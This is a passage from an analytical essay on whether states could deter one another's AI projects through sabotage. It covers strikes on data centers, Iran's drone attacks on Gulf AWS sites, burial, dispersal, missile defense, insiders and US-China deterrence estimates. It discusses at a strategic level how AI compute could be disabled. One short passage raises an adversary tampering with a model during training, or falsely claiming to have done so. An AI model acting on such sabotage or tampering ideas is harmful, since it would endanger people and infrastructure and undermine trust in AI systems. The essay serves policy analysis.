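Even so, American officials disagreed about what the strikes had achieved. President Trump said at once that the sites were "obliterated". An early intelligence assessment, leaked within days, put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months. In July the Pentagon's spokesman said it was probably one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months, and his inspectors could not establish what had happened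 to Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. This record is discouraging for MAIM, because the most capable air force in the world hit three sites it had studied for years, and a month later nobody outside Iran could be confident whether the delay was closer to three months or two years.

An ordinary data center would be a much easier target than Fordow because it stands above ground and is full of equipment that fire and smoke easily damage. A few cruise missiles of the kind used near Isfahan would probably put one out of action for a long time, and satellite pictures would show the damage. Attacking China's data centers would still be difficult, because there would be far more sites to hit and much stronger defenses than there were in Iran.

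No other country has carried out a raid like this. Britain came closest in 1982, when it bombed the airfield at Port Stanley in the Falkland Islands from a base more than 6,000 km away. Getting one bomber there and back took 11 tanker aircraft, and one of its 21 bombs hit the runway. Guided weapons have since solved the accuracy problem, but a country still needs tankers to strike from that far away, and few countries have bought many.

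### Burying data centers

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state cannot realistically protect a large AI project from physical attack. Above-ground data centers "cannot currently be defended from hypersonic missiles". The alternative is to build deep underground, which they estimate takes three to five times as long as ordinary construction and brings the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling a huge underground supercomputer is hard, and adding ten times as many chips later would be nearly impossible. Rivals could also sabotage the site during the years of construction, or threaten something else instead.

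The argument that burying data centers would take too long is strong. The largest data centers now take just under two years to build, and building them underground would extend that to roughly five to ten. At the present rate of growth in compute, a supercomputer designed today and finished in seven years would be far too small when it opened unless its designers had left room for thousands of times more computing power. The estimated cost is less of an obstacle than it looks, since it is only a few times the cost of replacing today's five largest data centers.

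Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and maneuver on the way, so they are very hard to intercept. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimates that China has about 600 and Russia has 200 to 300. Most of China's cannot reach the American mainland, so for now distance protects a data center in Texas from them. Distance protects a Chinese data center much less, because American forces can get closer to it.

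Burying a data center would protect it against some attackers much better than others. Non-nuclear warheads on Chinese or Russian missiles would do little to a hall under a hundred meters of rock, though they could still cut its power lines and block its entrances. The United States is the only country known to have both a 30,000-pound penetrating bomb and a stealth aircraft to carry it. If both superpowers buried their leading projects, China would lose most of its ability to threaten the American one with non-nuclear force, while the United States would keep part of its ability to threaten the Chinese one. Neither country is likely to do this soon, because a buried project would probably have to be small by today's standards.

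### Missile defense and Golden Dome

The United States has only a thin defense against ICBMs. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* counts 44 ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California, which the Pentagon designed to stop missiles from countries like North Korea and Iran, not from Russia or China. If commanders fired four interceptors at each incoming missile, 44 would be enough for 11 missiles. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimates that North Korea has ten or fewer ICBMs, while China has 400 and Russia 350. The interceptors can't stop cruise missiles, which fly far too low for them. Heritage also lists eight THAAD batteries and 15 Patriot battalions, which protect fairly small areas from shorter-range missiles. The army could station some of them around data centers, but it also needs them to protect troops and allies abroad.

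In January 2025, President Trump promised a far more ambitious system, now called Golden Dome. It is meant to use sensors and interceptors on land, at sea and in space to protect the whole country against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. Trump said it would be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, told the Senate that the United States could no longer rely on defenses designed for an older threat. A year after the announcement, CSIS's *Why Golden Dome for America* complained that the administration had released little information about the system and barely made the case for it, although the think tank itself considers that case strong. The military has set up a task force to operate Golden Dome, but no shield yet exists that could protect several dozen data centers from a large Chinese or Russian attack.

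Director of National Intelligence Gabbard told Congress in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (2026) that missile threats to the United States would grow to more than 16,000 by 2035. ExecutiveGov puts the current number at just over 3,000. The Defense Intelligence Agency expects China and Russia to have 5,000 land-attack cruise missiles each by 2035, and 5,000 hypersonic weapons between them. Together these make up about 15,000 of the total, and both types can carry non-nuclear warheads.

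If that forecast is even half right, China will be much better able to strike American data centers with non-nuclear weapons in 2035 than it is now. The forecast exaggerates how many missiles could arrive at once, because it counts whole inventories, including missiles that could reach the United States only from a ship or aircraft. Adams adds that China and Russia are probably developing ways to defeat Golden Dome. But capabilities forecast for 2035 may come too late for a Chinese leader who expects the race for superintelligence to be over by 2028.

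### Spreading the chips out

Dispersal means dividing a project among many smaller sites. Delaney lists distributed training, in which distant data centers work together on one model, as a way for the United States to carry on under attack, but notes that compute is now very centralized and that spreading it out would take time, effort and money. Developers are already linking their campuses for commercial reasons, so they will bear some of the cost regardless of any threat of attack. Dispersal also makes a project harder to find, because small data centers are easy to miss.

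A state with 50 usable missiles might disable a project spread across five sites but do little damage to one spread across 100. The United States could still attack 100 sites in a long campaign, and China perhaps could too if the target country were near its coast. Dispersal would not protect a project from one nuclear attack that Delaney describes, a burst high in the atmosphere that would damage electronics across a whole region, but such an attack would go far beyond sabotage.

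| Defense | Attackers it stops first | Attackers it stops last |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters and local air defense | States with a few drones, older aircraft or slow missiles, such as Iran | The United States, with stealth bombers; China and Russia, with hypersonic missiles |
| The present 44 interceptors | North Korea | Russia and China |
| Burial | All states that have only ordinary missiles | The United States |
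| Dispersal | States with few long-range weapons, such as Britain and France | The United States, Russia, and China near its own coast |

Each of these defenses stops weaker attackers before stronger ones, as better computer security does. Local air defense is the cheapest, and it alone would stop most of the world's air forces even if they could get near a data center in Texas.

Hendrycks and colleagues would prefer the superpowers to leave their AI projects exposed to attack. They compare burying data centers to building the anti-missile systems that the United States and the Soviet Union limited in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and they want a similar understanding about AI. They also recommend building data centers in remote places, so that a strike would not endanger cities. A strike would be easier to order if it killed fewer people, but remote sites in the American interior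 are also the hardest for China to reach.

The United States left the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and is now trying to build Golden Dome, the kind of national missile shield the treaty prohibited. Washington has presented it as protection for the whole country and has rarely mentioned data centers. If the shield worked, China would lose much of its emerging ability to strike American targets with non-nuclear weapons, and would have to fall back on hackers, agents inside the United States, or its nuclear missiles.

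## How can a state without long-range weapons reach an AI project?

A state whose weapons cannot cross an ocean can still attack a superpower's data centers if any of those data centers are near the state's own territory. Iran attacked American data centers in the Persian Gulf in 2026. If none are nearby, the state has to get short-range weapons or recruits close to them, much as Ukraine and Israel smuggled drones toward military targets in June 2025.

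### Iran's attacks on Gulf data centers

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February 2026. Before dawn on March 1, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates. An explosion nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Murphy, in *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*, calls this the first time a country has deliberately attacked commercial data centers in wartime. The drones were Shaheds, slow propeller-driven aircraft that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and they had to fly only a few hundred kilometers.

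AWS splits each region into availability zones, separate data centers with their own power and cooling, so that the region keeps running if one zone fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE at once, and one in Bahrain. Water from the fire-suppression systems added to the damage. Several of the UAE's biggest banks had outages, as did payment firms and the ride-hailing company Careem. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the usual backup arrangements failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once. An AI developer that spread a project over neighboring sites would have the same problem if an attacker could reach them all.

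Iran attacked Bahrain again at least once. Statement's *Middle East* reports a direct attack on the site in early April. On July 21 the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which runs Iran's missile and drone forces, announced that it had destroyed Amazon's main data hub there with cruise missiles. The next day, TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence for this, and Amazon's cloud region in Bahrain had already been offline for months. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) treated the July strike as real and mentioned satellite images of extensive damage, though earlier attacks may have caused some of it. By CNN's count, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centers in the Middle East by early August. One of these was Iranian, and the United States hit it in response.

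The Amazon sites were still offline in mid-September, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished as Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, and that it was still working on two others in the UAE, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Customers who had stored data only at the lost sites will not get it back. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) relays that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand. The company was replacing the equipment and promised another update "in the coming months", Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

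Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, so it had the money for repairs. But fighting resumed in July, and a company has little reason to install expensive equipment where missiles may land again. Six months is therefore a better measure of how long an attacker can keep a site closed when it can strike again than of how long the repairs would take in peacetime.

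### What Iran wanted

Iran gave military reasons for the attacks. The Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosted American military work there. Iran's Fars News Agency, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Digital Infrastructure is Now a Strategic Asset in Modern Conflict*, said more vaguely that the aim was to find out what part such centers played in supporting the enemy's forces. An American contractor told reporters that sensitive government work stays in facilities in the United States, although contractors' data may have been affected. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to help identify targets in Iran, though this doesn't show that Claude was doing this work in Bahrain or the UAE. Iran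 cited both Amazon's services to American military intelligence and an American attack on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin as reasons for the July strike.

None of these reasons involves slowing the development of AI. Iran was threatening valuable data centers to make the United States stop bombing. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI data center under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners. The caption read "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The map did show a location that had not been public, which two people confirmed to Reuters, as reported in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In October *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster PressTV, warned that further American attacks could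 endanger data centers, AI facilities and undersea cables across the region.

This had little visible success as a deterrent. When the fighting resumed in July, three months after the video, the United States bombed Iran nightly. A president who would not give up a bombing campaign to protect a $30 billion data center might still give up a risky AI project to protect one, but the Iranian case does not support that.

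### How much AI was within range?

The attacks are good evidence about r, the chance in the earlier condition for deterrence that an attacker can disable its target, but much weaker evidence about w, the chance that it would try. Because the United States was already bombing Iran, Iran had less to fear from retaliation than a country at peace would. A government that wanted to stop an American AI project in peacetime would have to start the war itself.

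The evidence about r also has limits. The Amazon sites were ordinary cloud data centers, opened in 2019 and 2022, and nobody has publicly identified them as places where a laboratory trained a frontier model. Most customers were running again in other regions long before September. A laboratory that lost rented chips in the Gulf could look for replacements elsewhere, but would have to compete for scarce capacity.

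Iran hit nothing on American soil, where most of the important targets are, but the Gulf could come to matter much more. Stargate UAE is the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the largest such deployment outside the United States. Five gigawatts is about a quarter of the total capacity of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracked worldwide in late 2026. The part due to open in 2026 is only 200 megawatts, or about 1 percent of that total. Iran can therefore threaten only a tiny share of the capacity American companies have now, though a large share of what they might build. If an American laboratory moved its most important training run to Abu Dhabi, a country such as Iran, which cannot hit Texas, could disable a frontier project with weapons it already owns.

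Six people told Reuters that the Emirati government was revising the plan, and four of them expected a network of data centers across the country instead of a single campus. Officials were considering putting some buildings underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains. The redesign also includes interceptors and jamming equipment. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, replied that work was going ahead as planned, subject to continuous review. Burying and dispersing the data centers would help against a weakly armed attacker like Iran. Air defense is less reassuring, because a drone usually costs much less than the missile that shoots it down, and Iran is close enough to launch large numbers of drones.

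### Did companies build elsewhere?

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, the Carnegie Endowment paper whose financial model appeared above, estimated what a 100-megawatt data center would be worth over its lifetime in each of ten countries. The UAE came first and the United States second, mainly because a typical project takes about 22 months to start operating in the UAE and 24 in the United States. That ranking ignores the war. The paper then adds the war's possible effects in two scenarios, which it describes as highly uncertain:

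| Scenario | Construction delay | Rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital spending | Result for the UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | First of ten |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% below the United States |
| Long war | 12 months | 20% | 1% | Sixth, 7.8% below the United States |

Even a long war would leave the UAE ahead of four of the other countries, including Germany, where a typical project takes 42 months. On these figures, an investor who liked the Gulf before the war would have reason to hesitate but not to abandon the region.

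The assumed insurance rate may be too low. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. If that is a yearly price, it is five times the rate in the long-war scenario. Owners might insure only part of a building's value, or the price may since have fallen, but an owner who had to insure the full value at that rate would find the UAE much less attractive than its sixth place suggests. Some owners may not get cover at all. An insurance broker told CNN that some insurers were uncomfortable with certain risks and that some clients were reconsidering whether to go ahead.

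Companies' actions are harder to interpret. American and Emirati officials had advertised OpenAI as the first tenant of the Abu Dhabi campus, with plans to take a fifth of its capacity. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI still had not signed a lease. OpenAI did want more data centers, and in August it leased a different campus with ten times the capacity it had planned to take in Abu Dhabi, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*. This doesn't establish that Iran caused the delay in Abu Dhabi, because large leases stall for many reasons, and OpenAI told Reuters that it was making "good progress" in the UAE.

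The most recent reports are more encouraging for the Gulf. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave 2026 as the opening date for the first 200 megawatts, though by early December only a few weeks of the year remain. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed further agreements there in those three areas. Gulf funds were also reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Those deals bring OpenAI money and customers without it having to put many chips within range of Iran. The big companies have so far stayed, as speakers at a June forum predicted when they said the companies "aren't going to walk away" (Combs, 2026, *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*).

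The attacks have made Gulf data centers more expensive to insure and will probably change the design of the largest one. The evidence that the attacks moved construction to other countries is thin, mostly one unsigned lease. If more companies did leave, Iran would have hurt its neighbors' economies but would have less power over American AI, because it can't hit data centers built in Texas instead of Abu Dhabi.

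Other popular hosts also have dangerous neighbors. Finland is among the top four countries in the Carnegie ranking and has a long border with Russia. India comes fifth and borders both Pakistan and China. Canada, also in the top four, is much safer. Russia could easily reach a data center in Finland, but Finland, unlike the UAE, is a NATO member, so Russia would have to be willing to fight the alliance.

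### Drones launched from inside Russia and Iran

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked five Russian air bases with 117 small drones that it had smuggled into Russia and launched close to the targets. One of the bases, in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. Ukraine aimed to destroy the bombers that Russia used to fire cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and about 10 of those destroyed. Most of the confirmed damage was at two of the five bases. President Zelensky said the operation took more than 18 months to prepare.

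The attack still achieved a remarkable amount with cheap weapons. Russia cannot replace the bombers it lost because it no longer makes those types, and Ukraine had no missile that could have reached Siberia. A small state might reasonably ask whether it could attack an AI project the same way.

Israel's operation less than two weeks later had a different purpose. When it went to war with Iran on June 13, its foreign intelligence service, Mossad, attacked air defenses and missile launchers with drones it had hidden inside Iran, after what Israeli officials described as years of preparation. Israeli jets were soon flying over Tehran, and Israel lost no crewed aircraft in the 12-day war, though Iran still fired some 500 missiles at Israeli territory. The drones were valuable mainly because a powerful air force was ready to follow them, and a state without one would get only the damage the drones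 themselves could do.

That damage would probably be too small to delay a leading AI project for long. Ukraine attacked five bases and succeeded at two, while an attacker who wanted to delay American AI by years would have to disable several dozen sites. A small drone can destroy a parked bomber, but a data center's chips are spread throughout an enormous building. The Shaheds that hit the Amazon sites carry much larger warheads than these small drones. Unlike Russia, which can't buy new bombers, a data center's owner can also buy new chips.

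Slow preparation is also a handicap, as it is for hackers. In the 18 months Ukraine needed to prepare, a developer could move its most important work to newer sites.

Both operations also made similar attacks harder to carry out again. Russia moved bombers to more distant bases and tightened checks on its roads. Iran arrested hundreds of people it accused of working for Israel and said it had found drone workshops. Security services elsewhere have studied both operations, so a country that tried this against American data centers would face people who were looking for such an attack, unlike Russia's guards in May 2025.

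### Insiders and hired saboteurs

A state can also recruit someone who already works at a data center, or pay a criminal to damage it. Insiders may be most useful for identifying which building holds the training run that matters, but they are also well placed to carry out covert sabotage.

Publicly known cases of hired sabotage suggest that its effects are modest. European governments blame Russia for a series of fires since 2024, including one at a London warehouse storing aid for Ukraine and another that destroyed a Warsaw shopping center with about 1,400 shops. The fires ruined many small businesses but did not change either country's policy toward Ukraine. In March 2024, German arsonists with no known link to a foreign government cut the power to Tesla's factory near Berlin and stopped production for about a week. A week's stoppage would be a nuisance to an AI developer, but to cause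 a long delay, a state would need recruits at many sites who all acted at about the same time. Each person it approached would increase the risk that someone would talk.

### Why a hidden weapon makes a poor threat

Iran can threaten the Gulf's data centers openly because it fires its drones and missiles from its own territory. Everyone knows that the weapons exist and roughly how far they fly, and publishing a map of a target doesn't make them less effective. The drones Ukraine used in its surprise attack would have been useless if Russia had known about them beforehand. Because they had to stay secret, they could not deter Russia before the attack.

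An invented example shows how hard it is to escape this. Suppose that a state has hidden enough drones near a rival's data centers to have a 70 percent chance of disabling the project, and that it would certainly use them. The rival's security services have a 3 percent chance each month of finding the whole network. After t months the state's chance of success is

0.7 × 0.97^t,

which stays above the earlier deterrence threshold of 0.46 for nearly 14 months. During that time the rival would hold back if it knew about the network, but it doesn't know, so it carries on. If the state announces what it has, the rival starts searching in earnest. With a 10 percent chance of discovery each month, the network remains strong enough to deter for only about four months. After that the state has to smuggle in another one, past guards who now know what to look for.

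The threat of sabotage has to last as long as a rival could build superintelligence, which may be many years. A missile force can sustain a threat for that long, but a hidden network of agents mostly can't. Hidden access to computer networks has a similar weakness, though hackers can sometimes replace lost access without sending anyone across a border.

A reputation can partly solve the problem, as it does with cyberattacks. Since June 2025, every enemy of Ukraine or Israel has had to wonder what those countries have already put in place, and that worry may have some deterrent effect even if nothing is there. A small state without such a record could strike one minor site as a demonstration and claim to have others within reach. But its victim would then search everywhere and might well treat the strike as the start of a war.

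A hidden network also gives its owner a reason to attack early. The owner risks losing it every month, so a government that thinks it may eventually need the drones will be tempted to use them while they still work. MAIM depends on states warning a rival before they attack. A state with only one secret network would give up its best chance of success by issuing that warning, so it might attack before a rival that had decided to back down could say so.

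## Can the United States and China deter each other?

MAIM is mainly a proposal about the United States and China, which come closer than any other two countries to being able to disable each other's AI projects. The United States has greater cyber and military reach, but it has little reason to sabotage anyone while it leads the race. China has more reason to threaten sabotage because it is behind, but it is less able to carry it out.

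### Why the pair looks lopsided

The researcher who modeled strikes on compute calls a preemptive Chinese attack "almost infeasible", because China would have to destroy many more sites than the United States would, with forces much less able to fight overseas. *Data Center Warfare*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, predicts that both countries will keep most of their data centers at home, safe from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". Distance makes the American sites much safer than the Chinese ones.

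China would also hurt its own project, because TSMC also makes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies still depend on heavily, some imported legally and some smuggled. The researcher expects the United States to answer an attack with a similar one, which would leave China further behind than before.

Suppose the United States has 75 units of compute and China has 15. To draw level, China would have to destroy four-fifths of American compute and face no retaliation. If China destroyed half of it and the United States then destroyed nine-tenths of China's, the American lead would grow from 5 to 1 to 25 to 1.

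A Chinese leader might answer that the aim was to prevent an American superintelligence, not to gain an advantage in chips, and that any delay would help. The researcher doubts the delay would help much. Americans would conclude that China was an immediate danger, and would be less generous toward it if they won the race anyway. Their government would probably move the project to protected sites under military control and push for AI powerful enough to remove the danger. An American strike on China would have the same effects there.

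### Why it might be mutual enough

China may not need to match the United States, if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about how MAIM works. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence reliable, including a visible launch, a known attacker and weapons that survive a first strike, and argue that most of them are missing or doubtful under MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that Wildeford and Delaney are judging MAIM by the standards of retaliation. Because sabotage under MAIM comes before any attack, a state doesn't need to reveal itself or have a force that can survive a first strike. China would only have to make American success doubtful enough, even if its own AI project would suffer more in an exchange of attacks.

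This is a good answer to the claim that deterrence requires equal forces. The point about anonymity is weaker, because a saboteur who stays hidden cannot tell the victim what to stop doing. A laboratory that suffers a series of unexplained failures may just hire more security staff. An attacker also could not stay anonymous while striking several dozen data centers with missiles.

The race is also close, which helps China. Epoch AI estimates that the United States leads in frontier models by months, so even a six-month delay might erase its lead.

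It is unclear whether Chinese hackers could cause a delay of six months, but China has shown with Volt Typhoon that it can stay hidden in American power and water networks for years. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group founded by former Trump officials, alleges that China already sabotages American AI and calls for Washington to go on the offensive in response. The public evidence is much stronger for theft than for sabotage, though the two overlap. One reader's reply to Wildeford and Delaney counts stealing a model as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the countries. Theft also gives China less reason to break anything, at least if it has enough chips to make good use of what it steals.

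CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise in which a simulated China attacked American transport networks. The attacker measured success mainly by the time it gained while the United States restored its ports. A three-day disruption could matter because American forces had to reach those ports immediately, but it would hardly affect a training run that lasts for months. China's existing access may therefore be better suited to a war over Taiwan than to stopping an AI project.

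Better AI will also help hackers only to a point. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a policy center at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that no cyberattack has ever disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every incentive to try. This matters less for MAIM, which requires disrupting only one project. But the article adds that even an AGI would have no reliable way into air-gapped systems, which are physically cut off from outside networks. The researcher behind the strike model expects American companies to isolate their most sensitive computers this way after a few serious attacks. Stuxnet did reach an isolated plant in Iran, but isolation makes an attack slower and more dependent on people inside.

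Delaney suggests that China might also tamper with an American model during training, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to use the model for military work, which is where a decisive strategic advantage would have to come from. A false claim would take China little effort. Washington would probably discount it unless China had some proof, but even a small doubt could lead to months of checking.

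China's easiest physical targets are still TSMC's factories in Taiwan, although TSMC now makes some AI chips in Arizona. Attacking the factories in Taiwan would mean war, and even a blockade could backfire if it frightened Washington into pooling compute, as in the strike model. If a war over Taiwan had already started for other reasons, China would have less to lose, and Delaney thinks attacks on AI sites in the United States would then seem less outlandish.

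### Delaney's estimates

Delaney's overall figure of about 25 percent is the product of three probabilities, each of which assumes that the claims before it are true.

| Claim | Probability | Main reasons to believe it | Main reasons to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% | A small lead could grow quickly once AI does the research, and Chinese spies would probably notice | China's nuclear weapons might still protect it, and many influential people there doubt that today's methods lead to superintelligence |
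| China will then delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | China could not trust any promise about how the United States would use such power | China may fear retaliation, hope to catch up, or find no clear moment at which to act |
| The United States will back down rather than risk a world war | 60% | Voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, and China might agree to stop too | Hawks might prevail, Washington might think China was bluffing, or the project might continue in protected sites |

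The numbers are one analyst's judgments, as Delaney acknowledges. They also depend on one another, since China is more likely to attack if it expects the United States to back down.

The 25 percent covers cases in which China has already carried out the sabotage, because the second claim requires an actual delay of six months. It is therefore not quite the chance that China can deter the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that Washington will expect sabotage and never start the race. Delaney mentions this possibility, but the multiplication does not include it.

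Two readers who replied to the essay disagree. One puts the first claim at 90 percent, because AI that can hack on its own will alarm Beijing well before superintelligence arrives. This reader gives a 95 percent chance that China would try the milder kinds of sabotage, but only a 20 percent chance of direct strikes. With a 70 percent chance that the United States backs down, the total for mild sabotage comes to about 60 percent. The other reader thinks Delaney's 70 percent is much too high, because China's leaders are mostly older politicians to whom superintelligence sounds outlandish, and the heads of Chinese technology companies can always assure them that China is only slightly behind.

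The second reader is probably right about the reassurance, but it has become harder to believe since Claude Mythos Preview showed what AI could do in cybersecurity. *Superpowers and AGI* gives some support to both readers. It describes AGI as a rising priority for Beijing, but one that does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley's, and might never do so.

If the Chinese government expects little from superintelligence, it has less to gain from racing to build it, so American threats would deter China more easily. But China would also have less reason to sabotage an American project, so Washington would take Chinese threats less seriously.

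### Can the United States deter the sabotage?

Wildeford and Delaney's main objection to MAIM is that threats of escalation can deter the sabotage itself. They rely on the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review for this argument. The Biden administration's 2022 review was more cautious but still kept a role for nuclear weapons in deterring a narrow range of very damaging non-nuclear attacks. Neither review mentions AI data centers, and it is unclear how the current administration would treat an attack on one.

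Wildeford and Delaney outline a strategy for the United States if it does not want to give in. It would commit in advance to massive retaliation, harden its data centers, and keep China uncertain about how far American AI had progressed. They admit that this is risky, but think it might be no riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

Whether such a threat would work depends on the kind of sabotage. Let r be the chance that an attack succeeds, as before, and p the chance that it brings severe retaliation. If D is the harm to China that success would prevent and C is the cost of the retaliation, attacking is worthwhile when

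r × D > p × C.

Suppose a cyberattack has a 40 percent chance of success and a 5 percent chance of bringing severe retaliation. China would then gain from attacking if American dominance seemed more than one-eighth as bad as the retaliation. If missile strikes on American soil had a 10 percent chance of success and an 80 percent chance of bringing such retaliation, dominance would have to seem more than eight times as bad as the retaliation. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases is so large that a threat of retaliation could easily prevent missile strikes and do almost nothing to prevent hacking.

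American behavior fits this. According to a Hoover Institution news digest (2026), the Justice Department and the FBI in August seized platforms that Chinese state hackers had used against critical infrastructure. Court documents reported the same day listed the Federal Reserve, NASA and the Justice Department among the victims of a Chinese state-sponsored group. Seizing platforms is a law-enforcement measure, far short of massive retaliation. Sabotaging a leading AI project would anger Washington more than spying does, but the first reader of Delaney's essay doubts that it would lead to war. The United States could sabotage Chinese AI in return, which would satisfy many people who wanted retaliation.

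Threats of retaliation also protect China. Beijing promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but the Pentagon has judged in its reports on the Chinese military that China would probably consider nuclear use if a conventional attack threatened its nuclear forces or did comparable damage. A U.S. president could not be sure that a large bombing campaign in China would stay below that threshold.

### Should Washington prepare to strike Chinese data centers?

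On August 27, 2026, CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. The report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and does not predict when it will arrive. It considers four situations: the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is about to build it, one has it, or both do.

Stokes wants Washington to consider in advance whether it would use diplomacy, espionage, cyberattack or military force if China were about to get there first. The espionage could include stealing the Chinese technology, which Stokes considers legally and morally justified because China has allegedly stolen so much from the United States. But Stokes concedes that American intelligence agencies have for decades not been organized to steal technological secrets.

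The last option would be to bomb the data centers that train and run the Chinese system, possibly before the system was finished. Wilkins used Stokes's remark that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" as a subheading. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires* quotes Stokes, in French, describing strikes as the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. At an online event on September 3, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify a strike.

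William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, replied that any strike would risk a war between two nuclear powers. He said it would be "the height of recklessness" to attack data centers because of how China might use them in future. Both objections are strong, and the second applies even if war could be avoided. Stokes's report acknowledges that nobody may be able to observe the moment when AGI emerges, and China's data centers are especially hard to map.

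Others doubt that the United States would have a good enough reason to strike. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* describes the view, held by advocates of foreign-policy restraint, that even Chinese dominance in AI would not be an existential threat as long as American nuclear weapons deter an attack. A president who agreed would have no reason to order a strike.

Chinese commentators mostly took Stokes's proposals as a sign of American anxiety or aggression. In *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), published by the Shanghai outlet 看看新闻 (Kankan News), the researcher Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute objected to treating AGI like a nuclear weapon. He expects AGI to be a foundation for nearly all future technology, much like the internet, which nobody calls a weapon. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, accepts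 that a think tank does not decide American policy, but argues that openly discussing such strikes damages relations and pushes competition over technology toward war.

This is a problem for MAIM, because it relies on each side understanding why the other feels threatened. If Chinese officials see AGI as Peng does, they will take an American threat to bomb their data centers as plain aggression against civilian industry. They may then harden the data centers and see no reason to slow down. American officials would probably react the same way to a Chinese threat against Amazon or Google.

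The United States and China have some common ground. According to an article from CISS, an international security center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, no major power wants to fall behind in AI, but no country can manage the worst risks alone. The article recommends putting AI safety on the agenda whenever senior Chinese and American officials meet. The two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Through such a channel, each side could explain which projects it fears most, and they might learn whether either would accept limits in return.

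### Which threats would each side believe?

The table applies the condition for deterrence in both directions. Each cell is a guess at r times a guess at w, the chance that a state would try that step if the milder ones had failed. China's w for cyberattacks and ordinary military strikes roughly combines Delaney's 70 percent with the first reader's 95 and 20 percent. Nobody seems to have published similar estimates for the United States, so the table uses China's for both countries.

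| Step | China against an American project | United States against a Chinese project | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage and cyberattack | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | Mutual |
| Strikes on chip factories | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | Mutual, but believable mainly in a war over Taiwan |
| Non-nuclear strikes on data centers | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | One-way, from the United States to China |
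| Strikes with ICBMs or nuclear weapons | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01 | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01 | Too dangerous to believe |

Spying is omitted here because it does not delay a project by itself, though both countries are good at it. The United States can also slow China without attacking anything, by restricting exports of chips and the machines that make them.

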